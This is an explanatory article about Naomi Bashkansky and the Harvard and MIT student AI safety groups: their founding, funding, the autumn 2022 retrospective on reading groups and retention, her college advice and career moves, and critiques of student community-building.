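# Naomi Bashkansky on running university AI safety groups

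## Bashkansky, the Harvard group and her forum writing

Naomi Bashkansky is an AI researcher who studied computer science at Harvard in the class of 2025. She was an organizer of Harvard's student AI safety group by the autumn of 2022 and later directed its technical programmes. She is a Woman International Master in chess, but had mostly given up the game by the time Nina Pasquini profiled her in Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024). Her research interest then was interpretability, the study of how an AI system arrives at its outputs. With the computer scientist Martin Wattenberg and the graduate student Kenneth Li, she had measured how chatbots gradually stop following their instructions without any sign to the user.

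She went on to OpenAI, and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists her among the people in the company's safety work. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) announced that she had resigned on 23 July 2026 and started the next day as a founding researcher at Conduit, which trains models to turn non-invasive recordings of neural activity into text. Two days after her post, Sunil (2026) reported the move in *OpenAI researcher Naomi Bashkansky leaves company to build 'telepathy' at Conduit*. Her two forum pieces about student groups date from late 2022, when she was in her second year and the Harvard group was less than a year old.

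### What a university AI safety group does

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. The Harvard group mostly read about one part of it, alignment, which is the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Running a student group is field-building rather than research. The EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines field-building as any work that grows, shapes or otherwise improves AI safety as an intellectual community.

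New members usually start with an introductory fellowship, a weekly reading group for newcomers to the subject that lasts about a term. Many groups adapt theirs from AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), a curriculum by the researcher Richard Ngo. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what people can do.) At Harvard the fellowship draws undergraduates, graduate students and postdocs. According to the AI Safety Student Team's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, applicants should already know the basics of machine learning, such as deep neural networks and reinforcement learning. The team's website lists topics including interpretability, learning from human feedback, and goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns the wrong goal in training and then pursues it competently in new situations. A separate reading group covers policy.

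For students who want to go further, groups offer upskilling (training in the machine-learning and programming skills that research needs) and sometimes mentored research projects. They also run retreats. The Harvard group and its partner at MIT, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), hold a weekend retreat together every semester, where students have built a transformer, the network design behind current language models, from scratch. A participant in the 2026 event, edwardf8, wrote in *Are we cooked?* that the two groups are among the largest in a network of college groups funded mostly by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

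Organizers compare notes on two public forums, the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) and LessWrong. The EA Forum is the effective altruism movement's own forum. LessWrong is a community about human reasoning and decision-making and, according to the directory *In-person AI safety communities*, the main forum for AI safety content. Users of both sites post essays and questions, comment and vote, and authors often post the same text on both. A retrospective is an organizer's written account of what a group did, what worked and what failed. Many retrospectives focus on retention, the share of people enrolled in a programme who are still attending at a later date.

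### The founding announcement

Alexander Davies, an undergraduate in the class of 2023, founded the group in the spring of 2022 as the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST). He told The Harvard Crimson a year later that he had come across arguments about the dangers of powerful AI after starting machine-learning research, and that he wanted to create the intellectual community he had lacked when he first became interested.

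On 30 June 2022 Davies posted *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* on the EA Forum. He wrote that the group aimed to encourage Harvard undergraduates to pursue careers in technical AI safety, and he wanted students at other colleges to start similar groups. After three months it had more than 15 active members, nearly all of them seriously considering such a career. The career figure is weaker evidence of the group's effect than it looks, because Davies had used "considering career in alignment" as his rough criterion for admission. Attendance is better evidence that the group was working, since a small set of busy students kept coming back.

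Harvard already had outreach on effective altruism and on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Davies thought a group for AI safety alone would have a clearer mission and could include people with other motives. He also wanted to pitch the subject to students as one of the most interesting problems humanity faces as well as an important one, so he focused the website and meetings on research, with little general talk of existential risk. He expected this focus to build members' skills and give them some legitimacy when they looked for jobs. He also thought it made for a healthier atmosphere, since members would be working to prevent frightening outcomes, not only discussing them.

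The group met on Mondays from 5:30 to 7:30, with dinner and no homework. Members spent about half of each meeting silently reading the week's material, often on paper, and then discussed it, so everyone had done the reading. They covered overviews of the field, interpretability work on transformers, and "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Davies thought the exact content mattered less than being together and learning something, but he doubted the format would have worked without a few core members who already knew the field well enough to choose good papers. He considered guest lectures optional and useful mainly for showing newcomers that safety researchers are real people. He attributed a fair amount of the group's success to small chores: messaging most members before most meetings, asking them to give notice if they would miss one, getting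 decent food, and booking a fancy room.

For the autumn he planned an introductory programme, machine-learning upskilling, and research projects of one to three people with paid advisers. He pictured these as a funnel that would produce more safety researchers. He also worried that the group could do harm. It might introduce AI to students who later help to build dangerous systems, speed up AGI's arrival, or make AGI a bigger topic at Harvard, with unpredictable effects. One of his precautions was to reserve upskilling for students who had finished an introductory fellowship and so had already discussed the risks.

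The post received 128 points and four comments, all warm. One commenter hoped Davies would share his materials. Another told future readers that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, was keen to fund groups of this kind. A third was glad to see a student group built around research and not purely around community-building, because variety among groups might give some information about what works. None of the comments discussed the possible harms.

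The most useful comment came from a reader who had recommended the "isn't this actually just an interesting problem?" approach before but had never been sure it worked. The reader suggested that it might have worked at Harvard because ordinary outreach had come first. Davies's own account supports this. Before HAIST began, organizers spent a full semester on existential-risk outreach, handing out copies of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and running reading groups and weekly dinners. Davies then wrote individually to people he knew were interested, and nearly all of them joined. He credited the earlier outreach with a big portion of the success. The results from spring 2022 therefore don't show whether a technical pitch would work on students who hadn't already spent a term on existential risk.

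### Three organizations and their funders

In the autumn the single group of about 15 Harvard and MIT students split into two, HAIST and MAIA, which shared programmes and many organizers. A third organization followed, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), which was announced on the EA Forum on 2 December 2022. This nonprofit supports AI safety work around both universities, receives grants on the groups' behalf, and runs machine-learning bootcamps with them outside term.

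The groups' leadership overlapped. One organizer, replying to a prospective student in *College Selection Advice for Technical Alignment*, disclosed that they led governance programming for both student groups and had co-founded CBAI, which they called a source of both "conflict of interest and insider knowledge". The same caution applies to most 2022 writing about these groups, since most of the writers were running them.

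HAIST kept growing, and by March 2023 it had 35 members from Harvard and MIT and roughly 50 other students in its fellowship, The Harvard Crimson reported. A year later, Harvard Magazine reported that about 60 undergraduates and graduate students took part in research and reading groups there. By then the group had its present name, the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), though Harvard had not yet officially recognized it. Davies had played down catastrophe on the group's first website, but AI Safety Student Team's *Our Mission* opens with the goal of reducing catastrophic risks from AI and goes on to chemical and biological weapons and the loss of human control.

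Little of this was cheap. In the founding announcement Davies thanked Juan Gil and an organization called Worldline for the first funding. The larger sums came from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and went through CBAI:

- Open Philanthropy recommended $151,678 to lease office space for HAIST, apparently in March 2023.
- It recommended $550,000 for education and outreach to Harvard students. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* gives the award date as November 2023.
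- In October 2024, according to Good Ventures, came $1,170,000 for the operating costs of AISST and MAIA.

Those three grants total about $1.87 million. Open Philanthropy gave a further $387,741, listed as *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Safety Field Building*, for CBAI's general outreach and teaching, including support for the two student groups. Harvard Magazine mentioned only "a philanthropic donor" behind the office and operations, but the lease grant makes it fairly clear that this was Open Philanthropy.

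It is less clear how much paid labour the programmes relied on. On the EA Forum copy of *College Selection Advice for Technical Alignment*, one commenter praised HAIST for having several full-time organizers. Another corrected this, saying that no organizer ran the group full-time, though three came close, and that the full-time operations staff split their hours among several organizations. Even by the second account, HAIST had far more paid help than most student clubs, and organizers elsewhere have to allow for this when they read advice from Harvard.

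### What Bashkansky has published

On her LessWrong profile Bashkansky describes herself as the group's technical director, still under its old name, and links to a personal website. As of late October 2025 the profile listed two contributions:

- *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, a retrospective on the autumn 2022 semester, which she wrote with seven co-authors. It also appeared on the EA Forum.
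- An answer of 16 December 2022 to the prospective student mentioned above, who had a place at Harvard and wondered whether to apply anywhere else. It exists only on LessWrong; the EA Forum copy of the question drew a different set of replies.

The profile has no other posts or comments by her, and no others are known on the EA Forum. The only known essay from her website's blog is the 2026 piece about leaving OpenAI for Conduit.

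The retrospective is much longer than the other forum text and contains nearly all the advice on running a group. Its eight authors write as "we" throughout and do not mark who held which view, so it is hard to tell which advice is Bashkansky's own. When the post went from LessWrong to the EA Forum, the co-authors' names did not transfer, and readers there could easily have credited it all to one person. The first summary written there described it as the reflections of "an organizer" until someone pointed out that seven more people had written it.

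The post names the people who ran particular programmes. Sam Marks organized the introductory fellowship and Oam Patel the research fellowship. Eric Michaud started a reading group on the science of deep learning, Trevor Levin and Kuhan Jeyapragasan organized the retreats, and Xander Davies wrote most of the outreach messages. The post mentions Bashkansky once, as organizer of the weekly socials at the HAIST office, where people new to alignment could mix with more experienced ones. She may well have done more, but the post credits other people with the work behind its best-documented lessons, which are on reading groups and recruitment.

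The organizers also did not agree on everything. In the comments, a reader who had helped start a group at the University of Southern California asked which activities mattered most for a technically able student who had finished the introductory fellowship. One of the Harvard and MIT organizers replied with a ranking and added that social events did not matter much to them. Bashkansky, who was running the socials, may have seen it differently. Her name on the post is good evidence that she supported it as a whole, but not that she agreed with any particular recommendation.

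Bashkansky wrote the college answer alone, in the first person, and introduced it as "initial thoughts, which others might disagree with".

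## The autumn 2022 semester and the advice drawn from it

The eight organizers posted *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* on 2 December 2022, two weeks before Bashkansky's college answer and shortly before the term ended. They hoped it would help other AI safety groups, including future ones. It received a modest 60 points and four comments on LessWrong, as listed on the profile of Marks, who had run the introductory fellowship.

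These are the main figures for the term, with some simple arithmetic added:

| | Reported | Works out to |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants to the introductory fellowship | over 230 | |
| Enrolled | about 130, in 13 groups | 10 per group |
| Still attending in early December | about 60 | 46% retention |
| Governance fellowships | 15 at the start, 14 continuing | 93% retention |
| Research fellows | 20 | |
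| People at the two retreats | 85 | |
| Organizers | over a dozen, each giving more than 10 hours a week | over 120 hours a week |

The organizers gave most of their attention to the introductory fellowship, though they had planned to spend more of the term on machine-learning upskilling and research, as Davies had announced in June. The change was mostly deliberate, because more strong applicants turned up than they had expected, but they worried about putting beginners first every term.

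By December a typical group of ten had shrunk to four or five. The governance fellowships did far better, with 93% retention, but they had only 15 people, so one more departure would have lowered that to 87%. The organizers' time added up to about three full-time jobs, or two hours a week for every introductory fellow still attending, though some of that time went to the office and the retreats. The authors knew that smaller groups could not match this. They advised getting one or two core programmes right before adding more, and said they had found this important themselves.

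Visiting researchers such as Chris Olah, who works on interpretability, and Richard Ngo took questions from students. Members debated whether research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its outputs) does more good than harm. A forecasting group held workshops and friendly competitions. At MIT, about eight people regularly attended a reading group on the science of deep learning. The organizers had started it to attract newcomers. It did not do this especially well, but it kept experienced members interested and produced research ideas.

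### Recruiting

The authors kept the technical pitch that Davies had used in the spring, and after a second term they thought other groups should copy it. They still wanted members to think about what advanced AI could mean for humanity, and made time for this in the programmes and in social settings.

Both groups advertised on the course sites, Slack channels and mailing lists of advanced computer science and mathematics classes, and through relevant majors, graduate programmes and student societies. They adapted the wording of their emails and Slack messages to each audience. They then asked well-connected members to recommend the programmes to people they knew, preferably by direct message. Many of these connections came from doing problem sets together.

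More than 230 applications is a lot for a group that had about 15 members at the start of term, so the outreach as a whole clearly worked. It is harder to tell which part mattered, because the organizers used the technical pitch and the personal recommendations at the same time, often on the same people. They could have sent two versions of an email to similar mailing lists and compared the responses, but the post mentions no such test. Recruiting through friends also tends to bring in people much like the existing members, a drawback the post does not discuss.

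### Running the reading groups

All but one of the facilitators had done research on their group's topic. Most were PhD students, and others had finished PhDs, worked as full-time researchers or spent time at relevant labs. The authors thought this experience improved teaching and discussion and gave the programmes credibility. They believed they had secured such experienced facilitators partly because they confirmed most of them over the summer. Any group can recruit early, but few colleges have so many alignment researchers nearby.

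The authors were glad they had adapted the AGISF curriculum and thought one written from scratch would have been much worse. They changed individual readings as they went. If groups that met early in the week got little out of a reading, the organizers tried to find a clearer one before the other groups met. Sometimes they gave different groups different readings to see which were better received. These comparisons were the closest thing to a controlled experiment that term, but the authors give no results from them, only their impression that better readings helped keep people engaged.

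Their most distinctive advice was to do the reading inside the meeting, as the Harvard group had done in the spring. The introductory groups alternated between reading and talking. The authors found that students understood the material much better, possibly because they weren't rushing through it beforehand, and that discussion improved because everyone had just read the text. The authors saw no sign that long meetings tired participants, which is a common worry, and thought the alternation might explain this.

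Davies, who posts on the EA Forum as Xander123, gave more practical reasons when he described the Harvard members' own meetings. He said that people come more readily when they have nothing to prepare, and that it feels good to sit in a room where everyone is silently reading. He usually printed the readings, because he thought some people learn better on paper but would never print anything themselves. He also kept spare readings for anyone who had already read the week's paper.

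This format takes more meeting time. AGISF originally had seven 90-minute meetings, or 10.5 hours, plus homework. The Harvard and MIT version had ten two-hour meetings, or 20 hours, with no homework. When the retrospective came out, the organizers were planning to cut it to nine meetings. The version they released in January 2023 with *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* has eight two-hour meetings, and they recommended it to any group following AGISF in person. They had refined it using participants' feedback and a lot of help from Ngo. The January schedule is therefore the better one to copy, since the ten-week version was a first draft.

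The January post also has the only survey results from the fellowship. According to *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*, participants in the Harvard reading groups rated the programme 8.6 out of 10 on average. Their average score for how much they were considering a career in AI safety was 7.4, up from 4.7 before the programme. The post warns that selection probably explains part of this rise. So many people dropped out that it could explain a large part. Suppose the 4.7 was an average over everyone who enrolled, and half of them started at 3.0 and half at 6.4. If the less interested half left, the average would rise to 6.4 without anyone changing their mind. It would be better to compare each remaining student's answer with their own answer at the start. The 8.6 could also be inflated if the people who disliked the programme had already left.

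Besides the format, the organizers credited smooth operations, good facilitators, printed readings and a high admissions bar. They did not know whether reading together would work online. The admissions bar is hard to judge from outside. Up to 57% of applicants across the two universities enrolled, which doesn't sound very selective, but the outreach had already targeted students with strong technical backgrounds. HAIST appears to have kept the format. Its later guide to the fellowship still describes selective admission, two-hour meetings around dinner time, reading in the room and facilitators with research experience.

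### The office, the retreats and the most engaged students

The authors counted the Harvard office among the main successes of the term. It was conveniently located, and the organizers got members to agree to work and socialize there regularly, as well as hold meetings. They thought members talked to each other, and to the introductory fellows, far more than they would have without it. This is plausible, but an office is the most expensive item on their list, as the later lease grant shows.

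They also recommended giving extra attention to students who combined strong interest with relevant technical skill. The organizers introduced these students to researchers and organizations through one-to-one conversations, question sessions and retreats. Newer students had often told the organizers that talking to professionals was very important in getting them more involved. Khire, yix and colleagues later gave similar advice in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, recommending that groups look deliberately for talent in their fellowships and invest heavily in it.

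The two retreats brought many of the most engaged fellows together with facilitators, research mentors and guests from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, the safety research organization Redwood Research, Open Philanthropy and other groups. The authors called the retreats "unusually impactful", even compared with other retreats. They cited several participants at each one who said they were now significantly more likely to go into alignment research or a related field such as policy, and many who wanted to stay involved with the groups or help run them.

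This is weak evidence about careers. The authors do not say how many participants reported a change, and some of the 85 attendees were already professionals. The students who came were often already the keenest, and people may well feel more committed at the end of an intense weekend than when they are choosing a job in the spring. The organizers would have had to ask the same people again a year or two later to find out whether the retreats changed anyone's career.

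### What the authors thought they got wrong

Attrition at MIT came first on their list. The MIT programmes lost significantly more people than the Harvard ones, though the authors give no separate figures. The introductory fellowship's 46% retention rate covers both universities, so Harvard's must have been higher and MIT's lower. The MIT programmes also started later, which makes the gap look worse because they had had fewer weeks in which to lose people.

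The authors suggested several possible causes:

- MAIA had no office. Its meetings were scattered among MIT classrooms, while almost all of Harvard's took place in one professional-looking space.
- The MIT programmes began later in the term.
- Fewer groups of friends took part together.
- MIT students might simply dislike reading groups.

They said they were still working out which of these mattered. Another possible cause, from their list of mistakes, is that MAIA ran no advanced meetings for committed members until late in the term. They thought this had kept the group from forming the kind of community that Harvard had.

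The Harvard–MIT gap is the closest the post comes to a comparison between groups, but it can't show that a student group needs an office, because the two groups differed in too many other ways. The authors planned to work on every suspected cause the following term, including opening an MIT office in February 2023. This was sensible for MAIA, but it meant that even if the group improved a lot, no one could tell which change was responsible. The authors also had no comparison with a group that used ordinary methods, and only one term of results on this scale.

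The second big mistake was running too many introductory activities. The authors thought this was understandable, since the groups were new and it was autumn, but they had tried so hard to appeal to beginners that membership was not much fun for students who already knew the subject. For the next term, they planned groups that would re-implement published papers, a more advanced course called Alignment 201, and more chances to do research or build machine-learning skills, including during the winter and summer breaks.

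The introductory fellowship took too long to reach technical material. Many fellows named recent interpretability work as their favourite part, including research on circuits (parts of a network that do an identifiable job) and superposition (the way a network can represent more features than it has neurons). But this came in weeks 7 and 8, after many people had left, and the authors wanted to move it earlier.

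That may be right, but the fellows who praised weeks 7 and 8 had stayed long enough to attend them. Their praise doesn't show that the people who left in week 3 would have stayed for interpretability. Some may have left because they were busy or because they didn't find the case for AI risk convincing. The organizers could have learned more by asking the 70 or so people who dropped out, but the post doesn't mention that they tried.

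The research programme also started late. The organizers had not planned one until well into the term and launched it only in late October, so most of the 20 research fellows did little research. They also regretted not doing more to get existing members into research. They had divided up the work badly too, and often did not know who was doing what, which led to duplicated effort and stress. With more than a dozen people each giving over ten hours a week, this probably wasted a lot of time, and other groups can avoid it without spending more money.

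### Questions from other organizers

The longest comment came from the organizer at the University of Southern California (USC), very probably aogara, who studied computer science and economics there. One of the Harvard and MIT organizers replied at length, probably Marks, since the writer mentions changing the fellowship's curriculum for the next term.

The USC organizer wanted to start a research programme but had nobody as experienced as Harvard's PhD students. The organizer asked whether students could lead projects themselves, with an hour or less of advice a week from a senior researcher, or whether the group should concentrate on teaching skills and placing people with researchers elsewhere.

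In the reply, the co-organizer described the Harvard and MIT research programme much more modestly than the retrospective had. The co-organizer guessed that it had between six and ten projects, with one to three students on each and almost no one with previous research experience. Most of the value was in learning, except in a few projects where a student helped with a mentor's full-time work. The co-organizer had told students in advance that some of the projects were probably useless for alignment.

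The co-organizer thought an hour a week from a mentor was plenty. But for a group without experienced mentors, they recommended machine-learning upskilling instead of research. They doubted that students would gain much from working on their own project ideas, and a badly mentored project can be frustrating enough to put a student off the group or AI safety. They thought upskilling was almost as valuable and much easier to do well. This advice is probably more useful to most student groups than anything the retrospective itself says about research, because the advice was written for a group without Harvard's resources.

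The two also compared curricula. USC had combined AGISF with material from ML Safety Scholars, a course that requires some machine learning and uses coding projects and published papers on topics such as robustness. The USC organizer had the impression that students preferred the ML Safety Scholars material, especially the coding. But AGISF made a better case that AGI threatens humanity's survival this century, and a good number of USC members were still unconvinced. The co-organizer admitted that Harvard and MIT had never considered ML Safety Scholars and probably should have. They had been dividing their programmes into those with coding and those without, which may have been a mistake.

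The co-organizer then warned that advertising an AI course will attract people who are excited about AI and care little about safety. Many applicants to the Harvard and MIT research programme had been like this. Teaching them has some benefit, since a few who might otherwise have gone straight into making AI more powerful may change their minds. But the co-organizer did not want to spend much effort training people who would do that work anyway. AGISF begins with several weeks on safety, so uninterested people can leave before the technical material. The co-organizer suggested that USC move more of its safety content to the beginning if too many people were finishing the course without engaging with safety.

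This advice is in tension with the retrospective's proposal to introduce technical material earlier so that fewer people would leave. If some of the early dropouts only wanted to learn machine learning, they left as the co-organizer hoped, and 46% retention is less of a failure than it looks. Nobody can say how much less without knowing who left. A curriculum can serve both aims to some extent by opening with technical topics that are about safety. According to the retrospective, fellows especially liked goal misgeneralization and specification gaming (where a system satisfies its goal as literally stated but not as intended).

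For students who had finished the introductory course, the co-organizer ranked research first, then further upskilling, reading groups and outreach. The USC organizer had guessed that outreach and facilitation would come second. Most Harvard and MIT members could not facilitate because the groups had so many better-qualified facilitators. The co-organizer gave little weight to social events, while the retrospective lists Bashkansky's socials among the term's additions. Both can be right if the socials mainly benefited newcomers.

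Most full members were too busy for the research programme, so in practice they had only the weekly meetings and the retreats. They picked readings for the meetings week by week, usually because someone in the group chat wanted to read a paper that had just come out. The co-organizer thought they had been lucky that this worked, and advised a more structured reading group unless most members had already taken a course like AGISF and accepted the case for AI risk.

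The co-organizer's top piece of advice was to have a call with Davies, who had shown consistently good judgement while building the groups. The offer was generous, but it also suggests that the groups' success depended partly on one unusually capable founder, and other groups can't get such a founder from a list of methods.

Gabriel Mukobi, president of Stanford AI Alignment, congratulated the organizers and said his group would try to replicate some of their success. He asked whether ten people per group was too many and might have contributed to the high dropout rate. The governance fellowships fit this idea, since they had 93% retention with 15 people split into two groups. But Mukobi also suspected that most of the governance participants were already interested in the subject, which would explain the retention just as well. He also wondered whether the retreats had been more like small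 conferences, and whether smaller, more selective ones would have let people get to know each other better. None of the organizers answered him in the thread.

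## Advising students on colleges and careers, 2022 to 2024

In December 2022, Bashkansky answered a high-school senior who hoped to work on technical alignment and was weighing Harvard against Stanford, MIT and Harvey Mudd, a small science and engineering college in California. The student had the impression, partly from Reddit, that Harvard was rigid about prerequisites. The student also thought the alignment community was mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area and had not developed much around Harvard.

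### Bashkansky's answer and the case for MIT

Bashkansky thought the student was wrong about prerequisites. In her experience they were only suggestions, and a quick email to the professor would get around them. She was taking a graduate class that term, and a Harvard friend had taken a few graduate computer science classes at MIT in his first two years. The one firm rule she mentioned was that students who don't pass out of Harvard's language requirement must take two semesters of a language.

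Other students agreed with her. One wrote that Harvard's mathematics and computer science departments never enforce prerequisites. But a first-semester MIT student had already talked their way into two classes, so prerequisites are little reason to choose one university over the other. General requirements differ more. The MIT student called MIT's "a pain" because the exams that let students skip them cover only the most introductory classes. A Harvard first-year had just taken a class on anime that involved essentially no work.

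Bashkansky thought MIT's classes were somewhat better preparation for technical alignment but took more time. She didn't say which mattered more. The extra hours leave a student less time to do research or help run a group.

She suggested putting minimal effort into applications to MIT, Stanford and maybe Harvey Mudd, so that the student wouldn't realize a few months later, when it was too late to apply, that one of them was a much better fit. She also thought it would be fine not to apply, since she expected Harvard to be no worse in general for technical alignment. Applying looks like the better option, since the MIT student had completed the whole MIT application in a day. Another commenter pointed out that a student with several offers can visit each college in April and pick the one they enjoy most.

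Bashkansky also offered to put the student in touch with people working on alignment at Harvard, MIT and Stanford. This may have been the most useful part of her answer, since the student could hear from people with no stake in Harvard's group.

The organizer who led the two groups' governance programming was much firmer and said the student should almost certainly apply to MIT. Some of the reasons concerned the student's own career. The organizer said MIT had a significantly stronger computer science department and a slightly nerdier, more truth-seeking culture, and that its degree would send a better signal. Harvard students can take MIT classes, but they have to commute.

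The organizer also considered what would help the field. MIT had more technical talent, but MAIA was smaller and less well organized than HAIST, so one enthusiastic member could make a large difference there, especially one willing to help organize. The organizer concluded that it would be good "for both you and humanity" if the student ended up at MIT.

The organizer's declared conflict of interest was substantial, since MAIA needed people like this student. The argument may still be right, and a commenter on the EA Forum reasoned similarly, advising anyone interested in community-building to consider colleges with fewer organizers than Harvard. But a first-year who joins a weak group to strengthen it will probably spend more time on administration and get less help from experienced members. The student should have weighed that separately from the quality of MIT's courses. Bashkansky disclosed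 that she was helping to run HAIST, so she had a stake too, but she still suggested applying elsewhere.

Another commenter doubted that alignment should decide the matter. They had judged colleges by their economics departments because they were convinced they would become an academic economist, and they were very wrong. They put the student's chance of ending up in alignment research at about 20% and advised choosing a college mainly for the people there, which they thought Harvard was as good as anywhere for.

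The 20% is a guess based mostly on one person's life. A high-school student who is already asking about alignment is probably more likely than most to go into it. Still, several people in this account changed their plans in college. The Harvard first-year had arrived intending to study physics but switched to AI safety. Bashkansky became interested in AI safety only after starting at Harvard, when she learned about the language model GPT-3 in a course and read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, according to 智东西's *00后天才少女官宣，已离开openAI加入脑机接口创企* (2026), a Chinese news report on her career. Both moved towards AI safety, so their cases don't support a figure as low as 20%, but they do support the commenter's broader advice not to choose a college for one career.

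### The forecast about Boston

Bashkansky also expected Boston and Cambridge to become an alignment hub within a couple of years, and intended to help build it. She named HAIST, MAIA, CBAI and independent researchers as the start of one. An organizer replying on the EA Forum thought Harvard was the best place for a student community, but said that not many professional researchers worked nearby.

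She did not define a hub, so her forecast is hard to score. The student side clearly grew. AISST (2024) reported that its members had pursued and released more than 24 technical papers and governance works since 1 June that year. But they had spent the summer not only in Cambridge but also in San Francisco, New York, London, Washington and several other cities. Students often go away for the summer, so this is weak evidence against a hub, but it suggests that many of the best openings were elsewhere.

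In autumn 2025 the computer scientist Boaz Barak taught a course on AI alignment and safety at Harvard. The course evaluation from Harvard (2025) lists 65 students, 44 of whom responded. The 35 who rated the course overall gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. Stephen Casper, who works on AI safeguards and governance, is now an assistant professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, according to his Berkman Klein Center faculty profile, *Stephen Casper*. A student choosing a college today would find more at Harvard than Bashkansky could offer in 2022, though some of it came later than she had forecast.

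### Bashkansky as technical director

As technical director in 2024, Bashkansky co-ran AISST's introductory technical reading group, according to Harvard Magazine. At weekends she led a machine-learning skills programme that prepared members with less technical backgrounds to do research.

The weekend programme met the need for more machine-learning training described in the 2022 retrospective. It only partly addressed the retrospective's other complaint, that experienced members had too little to do, because it was still a beginners' course, teaching programming to people with less technical background. The profile does not include figures for how many people took the course or how many went on to research.

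AISST's list of summer papers is better evidence that experienced members had more to do by then. Undergraduates led or contributed substantially to many of the 2024 projects, whereas the autumn 2022 research programme started too late to produce much. AISST can't take all the credit, because members did much of this work in other cities, probably with mentors from other organizations, though it may have helped them get those positions.

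Bashkansky and Gabriel Wu, her classmate and by then AISST's director, thought the group was also useful because university courses could not keep up with the field. Bashkansky said AI safety research had changed a great deal in five years. Wu said no Harvard class addressed the issue the way they thought of it, although some courses covered the ethics of AI. Barak's course has since weakened that argument, at least for technical students. Bashkansky and Wu also said the group brought technical and policy students together outside their departments, which is harder for a single course to do.

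### The appeal to duty

Wu had not always planned to work on AI safety. In a conversation about careers the year before the profile, Wu told Bashkansky that moving from academia into more hands-on safety work seemed unlikely. Bashkansky replied, Wu told Harvard Magazine, that academia might be more comfortable, but "it's your duty as one of the few people in the world" with the power to make change. Wu called this "such a Naomi thing to say".

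Her argument, as the magazine reports it, has three steps:

1. **Rare ability.** Students who are good at computer science and attend one of the world's top universities are among the few people who can influence how AI develops.
2. **Early timing.** They are starting their careers while machine learning is developing rapidly, so they have an unusual chance to affect it.
3. **Obligation.** They should therefore use that influence, even if they would find another career more comfortable or more interesting.

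The third step follows only if people who can do a lot about a serious problem, without sacrificing more than they can bear, have a duty to do so. It also requires that Wu could do more good in hands-on safety work than in academia.

There is a reasonable case for the first of these assumptions. Wu would probably have had a good career either way, so Bashkansky was not asking for a ruinous sacrifice. If AI was going to change quickly, waiting also had a serious drawback. The AI Safety Student Team says many experts think AI will match humans in all domains within one or two decades, and a doctorate alone can take five years. Bashkansky also held herself to a similar standard. She told the magazine that she probably wouldn't have time to pursue the grandmaster title in chess because she thought AI safety was so urgent.

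The assumption about academia is much weaker. Bashkansky had done her own chatbot research with a Harvard professor, and Casper now works on AI safeguards as one. An academic can also train other researchers and publish findings that an AI company might prefer to keep quiet. Wu may have meant an academic career unrelated to safety. That would make her point stronger, but the choice of subject would then matter more than the choice of employer.

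A student with rare ability might also be able to help prevent pandemics or develop cheaper clean energy, and the argument as reported includes no reason to put AI first. A student with the power to influence AI could also make it worse, a risk Davies had recognized when he worried that his group could do harm. Students who feel obliged to act quickly might be less careful about that risk.

Research takes years, and people usually do it better when they find it interesting, so Wu's interests were evidence about where Wu would be useful. Someone who stays in a field mainly out of obligation may also find it hard to admit that the work doesn't suit them. Bashkansky's argument is more convincing as a reason for Wu to look seriously at safety work than as proof that Wu had to do it.

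By the time of the profile, Wu planned a career in AI safety. The magazine doesn't say that the conversation caused this, and Wu had many other reasons to change plans while helping to run a safety group.

Bashkansky's own later choices fit the argument at first. 智东西 reports that she took leave from Harvard in January 2025 to join OpenAI's alignment team as a resident. She worked on the company's alignment research blog and appears to have posted *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog* on LessWrong. One reader asked whether OpenAI would cross-post its articles there, and another thought a separate website did more for the company's reputation than for readers.

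Bashkansky's reasons for leaving OpenAI in 2026 seem quite different from her advice to Wu. On her blog, she said she had joined Conduit for its audacious vision, brilliant people and fun problems. In a passage quoted in Ynetnews' *Chess prodigy leaves OpenAI to build startup turning thoughts directly into text*, she wrote that researchers at OpenAI could work only on "a narrow slice of The Problem", within the existing architecture. Her reasons and her advice may still be consistent, since she also argued that reading thoughts directly would let AI empower people instead of replacing them, and she may well consider that a better use of her influence. But she gave weight to enjoyment and freedom, which she had told Wu should come second.

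### Lorenz on young people in effective altruism

Frances Lorenz, who had helped to open the Harvard group's office, wrote about the risks of involving people so early. She described two worries about effective altruism's work with students in *Pitfalls to consider when community-building with young people*, which she posted on the EA Forum as Fran (2023) on 14 November 2023. The essay is about effective altruism in general and doesn't mention or respond to Bashkansky. It came out before the profile that reported Bashkansky's conversation with Wu.

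Lorenz used the term "Sprout EAs" for people who join effective altruism at university, or occasionally in high school, and then spend their whole full-time career in it. Her first worry was that they stay because leaving is hard. Many students graduate with little money and no clear plan, and are tempted to continue with what they know. The movement can give them a career path, a sense of meaning and a group of friends, and they could lose all of these at once by leaving. Some might be happier at more of a distance but forget that this is possible, or find it too unpleasant to consider.

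Her second worry was that the movement fills roles in people's lives that it was not built for. She illustrated this with three imaginary students. The first already likes biology, learns about biosecurity through effective altruism and enjoys a research career in it. The second is very active in a local group and works for the government, but lives with a friend from outside the movement and tests its ideas on other outsiders. Lorenz was not concerned about either. The third has only friends from the movement, lives in a house with its employees and feels that only a job at one of its organizations is acceptable. This student might accept poor working conditions, exhaust themselves looking for a job, or learn to say the right things to get one.

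Lorenz did not know how often this happened. She had anecdotal evidence that at least a handful of people had accepted poor conditions, and could think of a few cases like the exhausting job search. She acknowledged that other professions have similar problems. Her essay is therefore more useful as a list of things to watch for than as evidence that student groups usually harm their members.

It is still useful for judging groups like Harvard's. The second and third students might both attend every meeting and retreat and report a strong interest in a relevant career. An organizer who looked only at retention and career surveys would count both as successes. To tell them apart, the organizer would have to ask whether they had friends outside the group and felt able to leave.

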